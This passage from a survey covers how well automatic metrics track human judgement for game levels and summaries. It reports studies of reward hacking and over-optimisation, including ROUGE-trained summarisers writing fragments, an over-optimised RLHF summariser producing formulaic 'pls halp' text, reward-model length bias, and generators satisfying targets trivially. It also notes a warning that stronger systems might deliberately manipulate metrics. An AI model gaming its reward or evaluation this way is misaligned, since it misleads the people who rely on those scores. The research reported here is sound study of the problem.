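Two neural networks that compare images, DreamSim and CLIP, matched people best overall. The third-best metric compares how often each type of tile occurs and ignores where the tiles are. Comparing the frequencies of larger patterns matched people less well, and 4 × 4 patterns did worse than 2 × 2. Lucas and Volz's tile-pattern divergence also relies on pattern counts, so this result matters to anyone who uses it to judge whether two levels look alike. Berns and colleagues suggest that too few larger patterns recur across levels to give a useful comparison. Medium-sized patterns did much better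 on the Zelda rooms, which share a common layout.

Compression distance ranked below the tile counts in the main comparison. Mariño and colleagues had recommended it for measuring variety because a player study would take too long. Berns and colleagues made such a study practical by asking about three levels at a time, and its results suggest that a plain tile count is the better choice for measuring visual variety in these two games.

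The image networks also have drawbacks. DreamSim needs a graphics processor with 1.6 GB of free memory, which is a lot for a phone game that generates levels during play, and its scores are hard to explain. The researchers also used CLIP to pick a diverse set of levels, which could have biased CLIP's own result, although DreamSim did better. Agreement between participants was only low to moderate. Most importantly, participants looked at still pictures, and a one-tile change that blocks a route may barely alter how a level looks but completely change how it plays.

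*Mortar* (2026), which describes a system that invents game mechanics, directly tests an automatic quality score against people's preferences. Ten people compared six of the system's games, in three pairs, on how interesting, novel, frustrating, fun and easy to understand they were. The paper reports a general correlation between people's preferences and the score, but with only three pairs, random guessing would get all of them right one time in eight.

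Large-scale player data exists for difficulty. In Super Mario Maker 2, players build levels for one another, and the game records each level's clear rate, or how often people finish it. *What Makes a Level Hard in Super Mario Maker 2?* (2025) uses clear rates to study how difficulty relates to information such as a level's style and description. It leaves testing a formula based on level structure to future work. Clear rates avoid the problem of people reading a rating scale backwards, but they depend on who chooses to play a level and don't measure whether players enjoyed it.

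Some researchers still name metrics after experiences that the metrics may not measure. *Word2Minecraft* (2025) generates Minecraft levels from stories and scores their "enjoyment" by the share of tiles that players cannot walk on and the average path length to the objectives. An evolutionary algorithm that optimised the path length beat the language models on every enjoyment measure, which the paper describes as expected. This does not show that players would enjoy those levels more, especially as none of the metrics in the 37-player study tracked enjoyment. In *Evaluating the Expressive Range of Super Mario Bros Level Generators*, Schaa and Barriga (2024) compare three generators on nine metrics, but write that such an analysis should never replace evaluation by the intended audience.

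### Landmarks, monuments and beacons

Most of the metrics above treat every part of a level alike, but players don't. Hervé, Warpefelt and Salge (2025), in *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons*, argue that this is a main reason metrics fail on large and complicated content. A settlement has many similar houses and roads, and a visitor sees only some of them, depending on what they find interesting. Averaging over the whole map therefore gives most of the weight to things nobody looked at. In an earlier study, judges explaining their scores often pointed to specific objects and how these related to one another.

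The proposal is to find the parts that players notice and evaluate those. It defines three nested categories:

- A landmark is something that players can perceive and that stands out from its surroundings, such as a tower above low roofs.
- A monument is a landmark that also evokes a memory, a feeling or an atmosphere. In the underwater game Subnautica, the player starts beside a huge wrecked spaceship and can guess from it that they have survived a crash.
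- A beacon is a monument that also makes the player want to do something. In the Assassin's Creed games, tall towers invite climbing because they offer a view over the city.

Landmarks should be the easiest of the three to detect automatically. A program can test whether an object is visible from where the player stands and measure how much its height or colour differs from that of similar objects nearby. Work on isovists, the areas visible from a given point, already provides some of the tools for Minecraft. For monuments, Hervé and colleagues suggest asking players what an object reminds them of, testing what they remember after a session, or having a language model list associations. For beacons, they suggest models of player behaviour or recordings of where players go.

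Categories such as monument and beacon depend on the player as well as the object. A rare sword in World of Warcraft stands out to anyone because of its size, but only an experienced player knows what its owner did to earn it, and only an opponent has a reason to run away. A detector for monuments or beacons would therefore need information about the players, which level metrics have not used so far.

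Hervé and colleagues slightly overstate the case for the proposal. They write that earlier comparisons found few correlations, all weak, citing the 37-player study and the Minecraft study. But the Minecraft correlations for functional blocks and food were strong, though uncertain. They came from counting blocks throughout the settlement, whether or not a visitor would notice them. Dividing by the number of blocks the program had added was enough to keep the landscape from dominating the result.

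The researchers have not yet tested the idea and plan to build a landmark detector first. The competition's scores could be used to test it. If the researchers are right, a count of only the objects that a judge could see and would notice should predict the jury's scores better than a count over the whole settlement. With only ten generators, however, the improvement would have to be very large to distinguish it from chance.

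## What happened when summaries were optimised for ROUGE and for human preference

The rating studies don't show whether a metric still tracks human judgement after developers train a program to score higher on it or keep only the program's highest-scoring outputs. Researchers have tested this directly for ROUGE and for metrics learned from human ratings or choices, by optimising the metric and then asking people to judge the results.

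### Training a summariser on ROUGE

A neural summariser usually learns by supervised training, which raises the probability it gives to each next word of a reference summary. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, describe two weaknesses of this method. During training, the summariser always continues from the reference's words, but in use it continues from its own, so its mistakes build up. Supervised training also penalises good paraphrases and different sentence orders, while ROUGE allows some of this variation.

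They therefore tried reinforcement learning, in which a program produces outputs and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. For each article, it works like this:

1. The summariser writes one summary by always taking the most probable next word, and another by drawing words at random according to their probabilities.
2. A script computes the ROUGE-L score of both against the reference.
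3. If the random summary scores higher, training makes it more probable. If it scores lower, training makes it less probable. The bigger the gap, the bigger the change.

Paulus and his co-authors trained one version of a network with supervision, another with ROUGE-L as the only reward, and a third with a mixture of the two. Five online workers then rated the versions' summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles on a scale of 1 to 10.

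| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |

ROUGE and the human ratings both rise from the first row to the second. ROUGE rises again in the third row, but readability falls sharply, so a developer who looked only at ROUGE would have picked the version that people found hardest to read.

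For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, the summary from ROUGE-only training starts with two good sentences and ends in fragments, the last of which are "In" and "And". Its ROUGE-1 score is 50, compared with 44 for the mixed version and 41.58 for the supervised one. Words like "in" and "and" are likely to appear somewhere in any reference, which is probably why the fragments raised the score. The mixed version is readable, but it contains the false claim that Button was someone's team-mate in "the 11 races in Bahrain". ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward, because it led to summaries that almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

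The damage from optimising for ROUGE depends on how much of the text the metric controls. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), by Chen and Bansal, introduced a system that SummEval calls fast-abs-rl. Only the part that picks sentences from the article is trained with ROUGE. A separate part, trained with supervision, rewrites them, so rewarding ROUGE can't teach the system to write fragments. When people compared 100 of its summaries with those of an earlier system, they found Chen and Bansal's more relevant and more readable. Beating the earlier system was a fairly low bar, since the SummEval experts later gave fast-abs-rl a poor mark for coherence.

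### Replacing ROUGE with a learned reward

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* retrained Chen and Bansal's sentence picker with a different reward to isolate the reward's effect. A reward has to identify the best summaries, so the researchers first checked whether ROUGE could. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it was among the top two of the five summaries of its article. Only 39% of the summaries that ROUGE-1 marked as good met this definition, and ROUGE-1 found only 43% of all the summaries that met it.

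The researchers then trained a model on the human ratings of 2,500 summaries. It scores each summary using the article but no reference summary. On summaries held back from training, its Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.505, compared with 0.29 for ROUGE-1.

Using this model as the reward lowered the system's ROUGE-1 score from 40.9 to 39.2 but raised its average human rating from 1.75 to 2.20. The version with the learned reward got the higher rating on 75% of the articles, and the ROUGE-trained version on 15%. Repetition was part of the reason, since six summaries from the ROUGE-trained version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the other. The researchers limited the length of the new summaries to match the originals, so length probably doesn't explain the result. The test was small, with three people rating summaries of 20 articles, but a difference this large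 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006).

### Learning from 64,832 choices

Stiennon and colleagues applied the same idea on a much larger scale in 2020, using choices between summaries instead of ratings. They started with language models in the style of GPT-3 and trained them on the Reddit posts and their writers' own summaries. These supervised models served both as a starting point and as a baseline. The rest of the method has three steps:

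1. Raters read a post and choose the better of two summaries. The summaries come from the references, the supervised models and earlier versions of the new summariser.
2. The researchers train a reward model, which predicts from these choices which summary people will prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the summariser to produce summaries that the reward model scores highly.

The researchers repeated the steps as choices came in, and trained each new reward model on all the choices so far. The final reward models were trained on 64,832 choices.

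The researchers collected the raters' choices very carefully, because an earlier project had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers didn't. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. They also recorded how confident they were in each choice. The researchers trained the raters, discussed disagreements with them and dismissed the least reliable ones.

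The reward model gives each summary of a post a score r. Training minimises

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen summary) − r(rejected summary)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a predicted probability that people will choose the first summary. If the chosen summary scores 1 point higher, the predicted probability of that choice is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the researchers shifted the scale to give the reference summaries an average of 0.

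The reward for the summariser also includes a penalty:

reward = r(summary) − β × ln(probability under the new summariser ÷ probability under the supervised model)

The final models used a β of 0.05. If the new summariser is 1,000 times as likely as the supervised model to write a summary, that summary loses 0.05 × 6.9, or about 0.35 points, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000. Averaging the logarithm of this likelihood ratio over the new summariser's outputs gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Lucas and Volz used for tile patterns. Here it measures how far training has moved the summariser from its starting point. The final model with 1.3 billion parameters (1.3B) had moved 18 nats and the one with 6.7 billion (6.7B) 14, so their average penalties were 0.9 and 0.7 points.

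The penalty discourages the summariser from always writing the same kind of text and keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model has learned to score. Paulus and his co-authors added supervised training to ROUGE optimisation for much the same reason.

### What people thought of the new summaries

Raters preferred the 1.3B human-feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7B human-feedback model did better still, and 45% of its summaries scored 7 out of 7 for overall quality, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries by the supervised model of the same size.

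Some of this advantage came from length, because the human-feedback models wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Stiennon's team adjusted for this with a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from which systems wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the prediction for two summaries of equal length. After this adjustment, the human-feedback models' preference rates against the references fell by about 5 points, to about 65% for the 6.7B model. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

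Raters clearly preferred the human-feedback models to the supervised ones, but the human-feedback models got slightly lower ROUGE scores with the settings used for the human evaluation. When both kinds of model chose their words more randomly, the human-feedback models got the higher scores.

The models were trained only on Reddit posts, but they also did well on news. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the 6.7B human-feedback model had an average rating of 5.25 out of 7. A supervised model of the same size, trained on the articles' own highlights, averaged 5.40, but its summaries were nearly twice as long.

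The experiment doesn't show whether raters' time is better spent choosing between summaries or writing them. Collecting the choices took thousands of hours, and the researchers couldn't afford to have people spend the same time writing high-quality summaries for a supervised model. The supervised models instead learned from whatever Reddit users had written, including summaries as misleading as the one of the beach date. Learning from choices clearly beat learning from these references, but the advantage might disappear if the references were good.

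### How often ROUGE matched the raters' choices

The raters' choices also directly test ROUGE on individual summaries. In each row of the table, both summaries in a pair come from the same model with the same settings, so agreement can't come from favouring the better system. The figures are rates of agreement with a rater. "Longer" means always choosing the longer summary, and "more copying" means choosing the one that takes more of its word pairs from the source.

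| Model that wrote both summaries | Another rater | ROUGE | Longer | More copying | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised | 68.6% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 58.0% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B supervised | 70.8% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B human feedback | 60.4% | 49.9% | 55.8% | 52.7% | 62.3% |
| 6.7B supervised, news | 66.9% | 55.2% | 62.4% | 49.6% | 66.5% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the fair comparison is between the parts above 50%:

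share of the human ceiling = (metric's agreement − 50) ÷ (raters' agreement − 50)

ROUGE reaches 41% of the ceiling (7.7/18.6) for the 1.3B supervised model, 33% for the 6.7B supervised model, and 0% for the human-feedback model. On news, it reaches 31%.

The ceiling for the human-feedback model is very uncertain, with a standard error of 5.9 points and a 95% interval from about 49% to 72%. The raters may have agreed no more often than chance, or as often as they did on the supervised models' summaries. ROUGE's agreement rate has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the true rate could be as high as 54%, which is nearly 40% of the way from chance (50%) to a ceiling of 60.4%. ROUGE's 7-point fall in agreement between the two 6.7B models is more certain, because it is more than three standard errors.

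On the supervised models' Reddit summaries, length and the amount copied from the post each predicted human preferences about as well as ROUGE, although neither measure uses a reference summary. On news, choosing the longer summary agreed with human preferences more often than ROUGE did, by 7 percentage points. Comparing summaries with a reference therefore gave little or no advantage over counting words.

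ROUGE's fall to chance fits the earlier results for systems of similar quality. The human-feedback model's summaries were mostly good, so the differences between them were probably smaller and harder to judge. The reward model also lost about 7 points but stayed well above chance.

The 6.7B reward model agreed with a rater about as often as another rater did, and slightly more often in two of the rows. But on the 1.3B model's summaries, the majority choice of several raters did better, agreeing with a further rater 74.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the reward model.

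### Keeping the best of N summaries

Reinforcement learning has many settings that can affect the result, so Stiennon's team also used a simpler kind of optimisation to compare the metrics. In best-of-N, a model writes N summaries of a post, a metric scores them, and only the highest-scoring one is kept. The 1.3B supervised model wrote the summaries, N went up to 2,048, and raters compared the selected summaries with the references.

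A larger N means stronger optimisation, which KL divergence can measure here too. Let u be the share of the model's possible summaries that score lower than a given one. For a single random summary, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N, its probability density is N × u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, and since ln u averages −1/N for the best of N,

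KL = ln N − (N − 1) ÷ N

This gives 1.2 nats for N = 8, 3.2 for N = 64 and 6.6 for N = 2,048. At large N, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats.

Selecting by ROUGE peaked at a smaller N, and at a much lower preference rate, than selecting by any of the three reward models tested. The preference rate also fell much faster after the peak. ROUGE did worse despite an unfair advantage. Because ROUGE is computed from the reference, selecting by it meant choosing the summary most similar to the text raters would compare it with, which no summariser could do for a new post.

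### Faults in the reward model

A reward model can also mislead if training pushes its score too far, a problem called over-optimisation. Stiennon's team used an earlier 1.3B reward model to train a series of summarisers with different penalties for moving away from the supervised model. Light optimisation produced summaries that raters liked better. As optimisation increased, raters' preference fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually predicted and actual preference were negatively correlated.

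The summariser that moved furthest from its starting point, by 250 nats, had converged on a strange formula. One summary, about a fridge that a landlord hadn't repaired, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Others describe a roommate, an employee and a girlfriend in nearly the same words, and most end with a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still convey roughly what each post is about, which may be why the reward model still scored them highly.

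The reward model also showed weaknesses on more ordinary summaries. Raters edited summaries to improve them, and then other raters and the reward model compared the edited versions with the originals. The figures below are from the paper's appendix; the main text gives slightly different ones.

| Edit made the summary | Raters preferred the edit | 6.7B reward model scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
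| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% |

The overall figures are close, but the reward model undervalued improvements that shortened a summary. Training a summariser on it therefore somewhat favours summaries that are longer than people want.

The same appendix reports tests with deliberately damaged summaries. When the researchers swapped the people's roles in a summary, the 6.7B reward model scored the original higher 97.4% of the time. ROUGE-1 can't detect a swap like this if the words stay the same. The reward model also scored the first three sentences of an article or post higher than a shuffled version 75.5% of the time.

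The 6.7B model also gave some odd scores. It scored a post's title printed twice above the title printed once in 42% of cases. It scored three random sentences from a post above the human-written reference in about 40% of cases, perhaps partly because of its bias towards length.

The smaller, 1.3B reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that included a request for advice. The researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't looking for advice. This raised the 1.3B model's score in 66% of cases, compared with about 25% for the 6.7B model. Most of the training posts came from forums about relationships, where such a question is often part of a good summary. The smaller model had probably learned to score the question highly everywhere, which might also explain the pleas for help in the over-optimised summaries.

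Doubling the number of choices in the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

### Goodhart's law

These results are examples of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording is too strong for the experiments above, because moderate training on ROUGE or on a reward model improved the summaries, and only further training made them worse.

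Gao and his co-authors discuss four explanations for the effect, which they take from a 2018 paper by Manheim and Garrabrant.

The simplest is noise. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with an average of 0. Then

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the error has three times the variance of the quality, a summary that scores 4 has an expected quality of 1, because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. The correlation between score and quality in this example is 0.5, about the same as for the learned reward in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. With this kind of noise, expected quality rises more slowly than the score, but it still rises, so the noise can't explain why readability fell from 7.04 to 4.18.

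The fall in quality is easier to explain if scores stop tracking quality when outputs are unusual. Summaries by people or by supervised models are mostly grammatical, so a higher overlap with the reference often means better coverage. Training on ROUGE alone produced summaries that people and supervised models rarely write, which could overlap heavily with the reference and still be hard to read. Similarly, the reward model's scores stopped tracking quality on the extreme summariser's output, which was far less normal than the text the reward model had learned from. Gao and colleagues believe this is the main reason quality eventually falls in their experiments.

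A metric can also rely on something that accompanies quality without causing it. Informative summaries tend to be longer, so length partly predicts which summaries people choose. But a metric that rewards length will also reward padding, which adds no information.

The last explanation is that a program deliberately manipulates the metric. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their findings might not hold for systems that can.

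### Measuring how far optimisation can go

Tracing precisely how quality rises and falls would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised for the smaller models' scores and measured how the gold score changed. The tasks were general written instructions, not only summaries.

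If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how fast the score improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. In best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or an N of about 150. The whole gain is gone at d = 4, but reaching that point would take an N of about 24 million.

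The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but it didn't over-optimise more.

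Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it only acted like stopping training earlier. If this also applies to summaries, Stiennon's penalty helped mainly by keeping the summariser from moving too far from its starting point. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods of optimisation. Stiennon's team found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning produced summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, but reinforcement learning moved further from the supervised model to reach it. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moved further. The final summarisers, at 14 and 18 nats, had therefore not necessarily undergone two or three times as much useful optimisation as the best of 2,048.

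*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and others, also found over-optimisation in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, though another simple curve fitted about equally well. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The language model GPT-4 acted as the judge in these experiments, so the results depend on how closely its judgements match people's.

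Choices cost money, so it matters how much each additional one helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution. If M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence and σ now the standard deviation of quality, the average gain can't exceed

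σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second part of the limit has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of n normally distributed values lies at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. However good the training method is, it can't identify a better answer than the best one it has information about.

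The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), doubling Stiennon's 64,832 choices would raise the gain by only about 3%. The formula also suggests that K should grow roughly with ln(pM), because moving further than the data support risks over-optimisation. For 64,832 choices, ln M is about 11, not far from the 14 and 18 nats of Stiennon's final models. This comparison is very rough, because p is unknown and reinforcement learning covers more distance for the same gain.

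To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then measured the highest gold score that best-of-N could reach with N up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and one based on ln M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to favour either. For the two larger reward models, the √(ln M) curve fitted better. Both curves flatten quickly, and curves proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse.

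The pattern also held when the researchers made the labels noisy, so that about a third contradicted the gold model. Stiennon's raters were about as inconsistent, disagreeing with one another on 28% of the training comparisons. But random errors are easier to average out than a preference raters share, such as a liking for summaries that sound complete. Gao and colleagues describe the gap between what raters choose and what people really want as a separate source of over-optimisation, and no experiment with a gold model can measure that gap. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human choices to future work.

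## Level generators that optimise a metric

Researchers have optimised summarisers for ROUGE or a learned reward and then asked people to judge the results. Researchers who generate levels have been optimising metrics for just as long, but most stopped once the score was high and did not ask players to judge the levels. There is therefore far more evidence on whether level generators meet their targets than on whether players like the levels.

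### Ways to drive a generator with a metric

A metric can steer a generator in several ways:

- **Evolutionary search:** A program makes a batch of levels and scores each one with a formula called the fitness function. It keeps the best levels, changes them slightly at random and repeats.
- **Latent-space search:** A neural network trained on existing levels turns a short list of numbers into a level, and the search changes the numbers instead of the tiles. The results should therefore look roughly like the training levels.
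- **Reinforcement learning:** A neural network builds a level step by step and receives the metric as its reward. Once trained, it can produce new levels without a search.
- **Filtering:** A solver tries each level, and the program discards the ones it can't finish. If 15% of a generator's levels are solvable, it needs about seven attempts for each level it keeps.

Many systems combine optimising a metric with checking that levels can be finished. *Experience-Driven PCG via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, uses rewards to train a Mario level generator. When the generator builds levels during play, it replaces any section that an agent can't finish.

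### One search from start to finish

Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, searched for Mario levels that were solvable and either hard or easy. Their system works like this:

1. The researchers slide a window of 28 by 14 tiles, as wide as the game's screen, along one original level. This gives 173 overlapping sections.
2. They train two neural networks on the sections, an arrangement called a generative adversarial network (GAN). One network turns 32 random numbers into a section, and the other tries to tell its output from the real ones. After training, they keep only the first.
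3. A search algorithm called CMA-ES draws 14 lists of 32 numbers, and the network turns each list into a section.
4. Robin Baumgarten's A* agent plays every section ten times, and the program records how far it gets and how often it jumps.
5. The program computes the fitness of each section, and CMA-ES shifts its next draws towards the lists that did best.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the program has scored up to 1,000 sections, which takes about 70 rounds.

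The researchers used the number of jumps as a stand-in for difficulty. If p is the share of the section that the agent completes, the two fitness functions are

hard sections: −p if the agent fails, −p − jumps if it finishes

easy sections: 60 − p if the agent fails, jumps − p if it finishes

Lower values are better. The formula adds 60 when the agent fails to finish a section, so that impossible sections score worse than easy ones. An easy section that the agent finishes with five jumps scores 5 − 1 = 4. A section that traps the agent nine tenths of the way along scores 59.1. Without the 60, it would score −0.9, and the search would select it over the easy section. Volz and colleagues chose 60 after trial runs.

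The search mostly found easy and hard sections as intended. One of the best easy sections needs only one jump, over a single enemy. Some of the best hard sections look fine, but others contain broken pipes, which don't lower their scores because neither formula includes appearance. An agent stuck under an overhang can also jump repeatedly, which inflates the jump count, so the researchers averaged ten attempts.

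Volz and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a link between jumps and difficulty. The assumption did not hold for the short levels that volunteers rated for Reis and his co-authors, where levels with more required jumps got slightly lower difficulty ratings. A search could therefore increase the number of jumps without making levels harder for people. Volz and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept and report no player ratings.

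### High solvability scores

*Super Mario as a String* (Summerville and Mateas, 2015) reports the best-known solvability result. Summerville and Mateas trained neural networks on 39 levels from Super Mario Bros. and its Japanese sequel to write a level one tile at a time, predicting each tile from the ones before it. For half of the eight versions of the network, they first ran an A* agent through the training levels and marked its paths, so that the network learned to draw a route along with the level. They also varied whether the network read the columns alternately upwards and downwards ("snaking") and whether the data marked how far along the level each column was.

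Each network then generated 4,000 levels. The agent could finish 93% to 97% of them when the training data included paths, compared with 37% to 67% when it didn't. The previous best for a generator that learned from examples was 66%.

| Levels | Solvable | Empty space the player can reach | Leniency (higher is harder) | Jumps that an obstacle forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 76% | 71.2 | 12.1 |
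| No additions | 67% | 55% | 47.7 | 10.7 |
| Paths only | 96% | 72% | 59.6 | 12.2 |
| Paths, snaking and markers | 97% | 68% | 42.1 | 8.0 |

The version with paths only scores one point lower on solvability than the network that reached 97%, but its levels are closer to the originals on six of the other eight metrics, including the three in the table. Someone who chose a generator by solvability alone would get levels with fewer hazards and a third fewer forced jumps.

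The networks imitated levels that had a solution drawn in, rather than optimising solvability, and the same kind of agent that drew the solutions tested the levels they generated. Summerville and Mateas warn that, until a program can tell how good or fun a level is, researchers must look at examples to check that the metrics match what people perceive as quality. They printed ten randomly chosen levels and published the rest online, but didn't collect ratings.

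Solvability is a poor measure of level quality, because some evolved levels score almost twice as high on it as Nintendo's originals. *Mario Level Generation From Mechanics Using Scene Stitching* (2020) evolved levels to match the order of game events in playthroughs of three original levels. Baumgarten's agent finished close to 100% of the evolved levels but only 52% of the originals, even with the underwater and castle levels excluded.

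### A formula for fun

Wang, Liu and Yannakakis (2022), in *The Fun Facets of Mario*, tried to optimise something closer to what players want. They started from the game designer Raph Koster's theory that a game is fun while players are still learning from it, when its challenges are neither familiar nor too hard. They took this to mean that each section of a level should differ moderately from the previous ones.

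They measure the difference D between two sections in two ways. One compares how often each 2 × 2 tile pattern occurs, much like the divergence of Lucas and Volz. The other compares the paths that an agent takes through the sections. For each earlier section, the new one gets

score = the smaller of r and 1 − |D − g| ÷ g

where g is the ideal difference and r caps the score. The cap is 0.8 for the section just before, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the three before that, because players' memories fade. The fun value is the sum of the four scores divided by the sum of the caps, so it can't exceed 1.

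For tile patterns, g is 0.1. A section that differs from the previous one by between 0.08 and 0.12 scores the full 0.8, and one that differs by 0.3 scores −1. An exact copy and a section that differs by 0.2 both score 0, though players seem unlikely to find them equally dull.

Wang and his co-authors tested the formulas on 729 stretches of human-designed Mario levels and 1,000 random levels from a GAN. Most of the human-designed stretches scored highly on both kinds of variety, while the random levels' scores were scattered. The researchers chose the ideal differences after trying several values on the same two sets of levels, and many of the 729 stretches overlap, which weakens this evidence. Distinguishing Nintendo's levels from random ones is also much easier than distinguishing fun levels from competent ones. The researchers call it a strong assumption that human-designed levels represent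 fun.

They then used the formulas as rewards in reinforcement learning and added a reward for solvability. The network takes the last four sections as input and outputs the numbers from which a GAN builds the next one. After 25 sections, a program repairs any broken pipes, an agent plays the whole level, and the network receives its rewards.

| Variety rewarded | Fun value, tile patterns | Fun value, paths | Sections the agent couldn't finish |
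|---|---|---|---|
| Paths | 0.685 | 0.938 | 0.5% |
| Tile patterns | 0.974 | 0.826 | 0.0% |
| Both | 0.975 | 0.946 | 0.1% |
| None (random sections) | 0.493 | 0.536 | 17.2% |

The researchers found that levels from the generator in the first row had a "monotonous feel", although the generator beat random sections on both kinds of variety. They thought rewarding both kinds produced more interesting levels. The researchers based these judgements on their own impressions of a few examples, and they call for tests with players.

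Wang and colleagues trained generators with a "runner" agent that heads for the exit, a "killer" that hunts enemies, and a "collector" that goes after coins. The generator trained with the killer produced fewer enemies, and the one trained with the collector produced fewer coins, because many enemies or coins would have made those agents' paths vary too much, which lowers the fun value. Few designers would want this result, since a player who loves coins would get a level with fewer of them.

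Solvability also depended on the agent. The runner failed on only 0.2% of the sections from the generator trained with it, but the killer failed on 68% of them and the collector on 47%. People who stop for coins and enemies might have trouble with these levels too.

### Targets met in unwelcome ways

Some generators meet their targets by doing as little as possible. *Multi-Objective level generator generation with Marahel* (2020) evolved generators that each had to turn a random map into a level with certain properties. In a game based on Zelda, the random map already contained everything a level needed, so the generator learned to just delete the extra objects. The paper suggests rewarding improvement over the starting map instead of closeness to a fixed target.

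*Baba is Y'all* (2020) describes a website where people and an evolutionary algorithm design puzzle levels together. The fitness function combines tile-pattern divergence with a simple playability check and the proportions of empty tiles and unnecessary objects. The algorithm tends to produce minimal levels, whereas human designers often add "useless" tiles for decoration or to give a level a theme. Users can add these tiles by editing the level afterwards.

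In *Experience-Driven PCG via Reinforcement Learning*, the generator solved its playability problems by placing more ground. With all three rewards, it made mostly linear levels with few gaps and little to explore. The paper attributes this partly to the predictable agent that played the levels during training.

*Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case with human evidence. The researchers generated levels for Lode Runner, a 1983 puzzle game in which the player collects gold while avoiding enemies. They describe levels made by reinforcement learning as sometimes "downright ugly", and compared them with levels from Wave Function Collapse, an algorithm that copies small tile patterns from an example and follows the example's rules about which patterns can be neighbours. The Wave Function Collapse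 levels look right, but fewer than 2% were playable, compared with 15% for reinforcement learning.

The researchers combined reinforcement learning with Wave Function Collapse by letting reinforcement learning choose only among the patterns that Wave Function Collapse allows. The best combined version produced mostly playable levels that resembled the originals. Eighteen people then each compared five random pairs of levels, using pictures and without playing them. Levels from reinforcement learning alone were more playable than those from Wave Function Collapse, but participants did not judge them to be. The researchers suspect that the visual clutter put people off. Participants judged only one of the two combined versions in the survey more playable than plain Wave Function Collapse. With about 90 comparisons spread over four generators, small differences could easily be due to chance.

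The playability measure is also questionable. It is the share of the gold that a simplified player can reach without digging, although Lode Runner players dig through bricks to open new routes and trap enemies. Only 22.67% of the original levels count as playable by this measure. Bhaumik and colleagues acknowledge that the generator will learn to avoid layouts that need digging, so optimisation removes part of what makes the game a puzzle.

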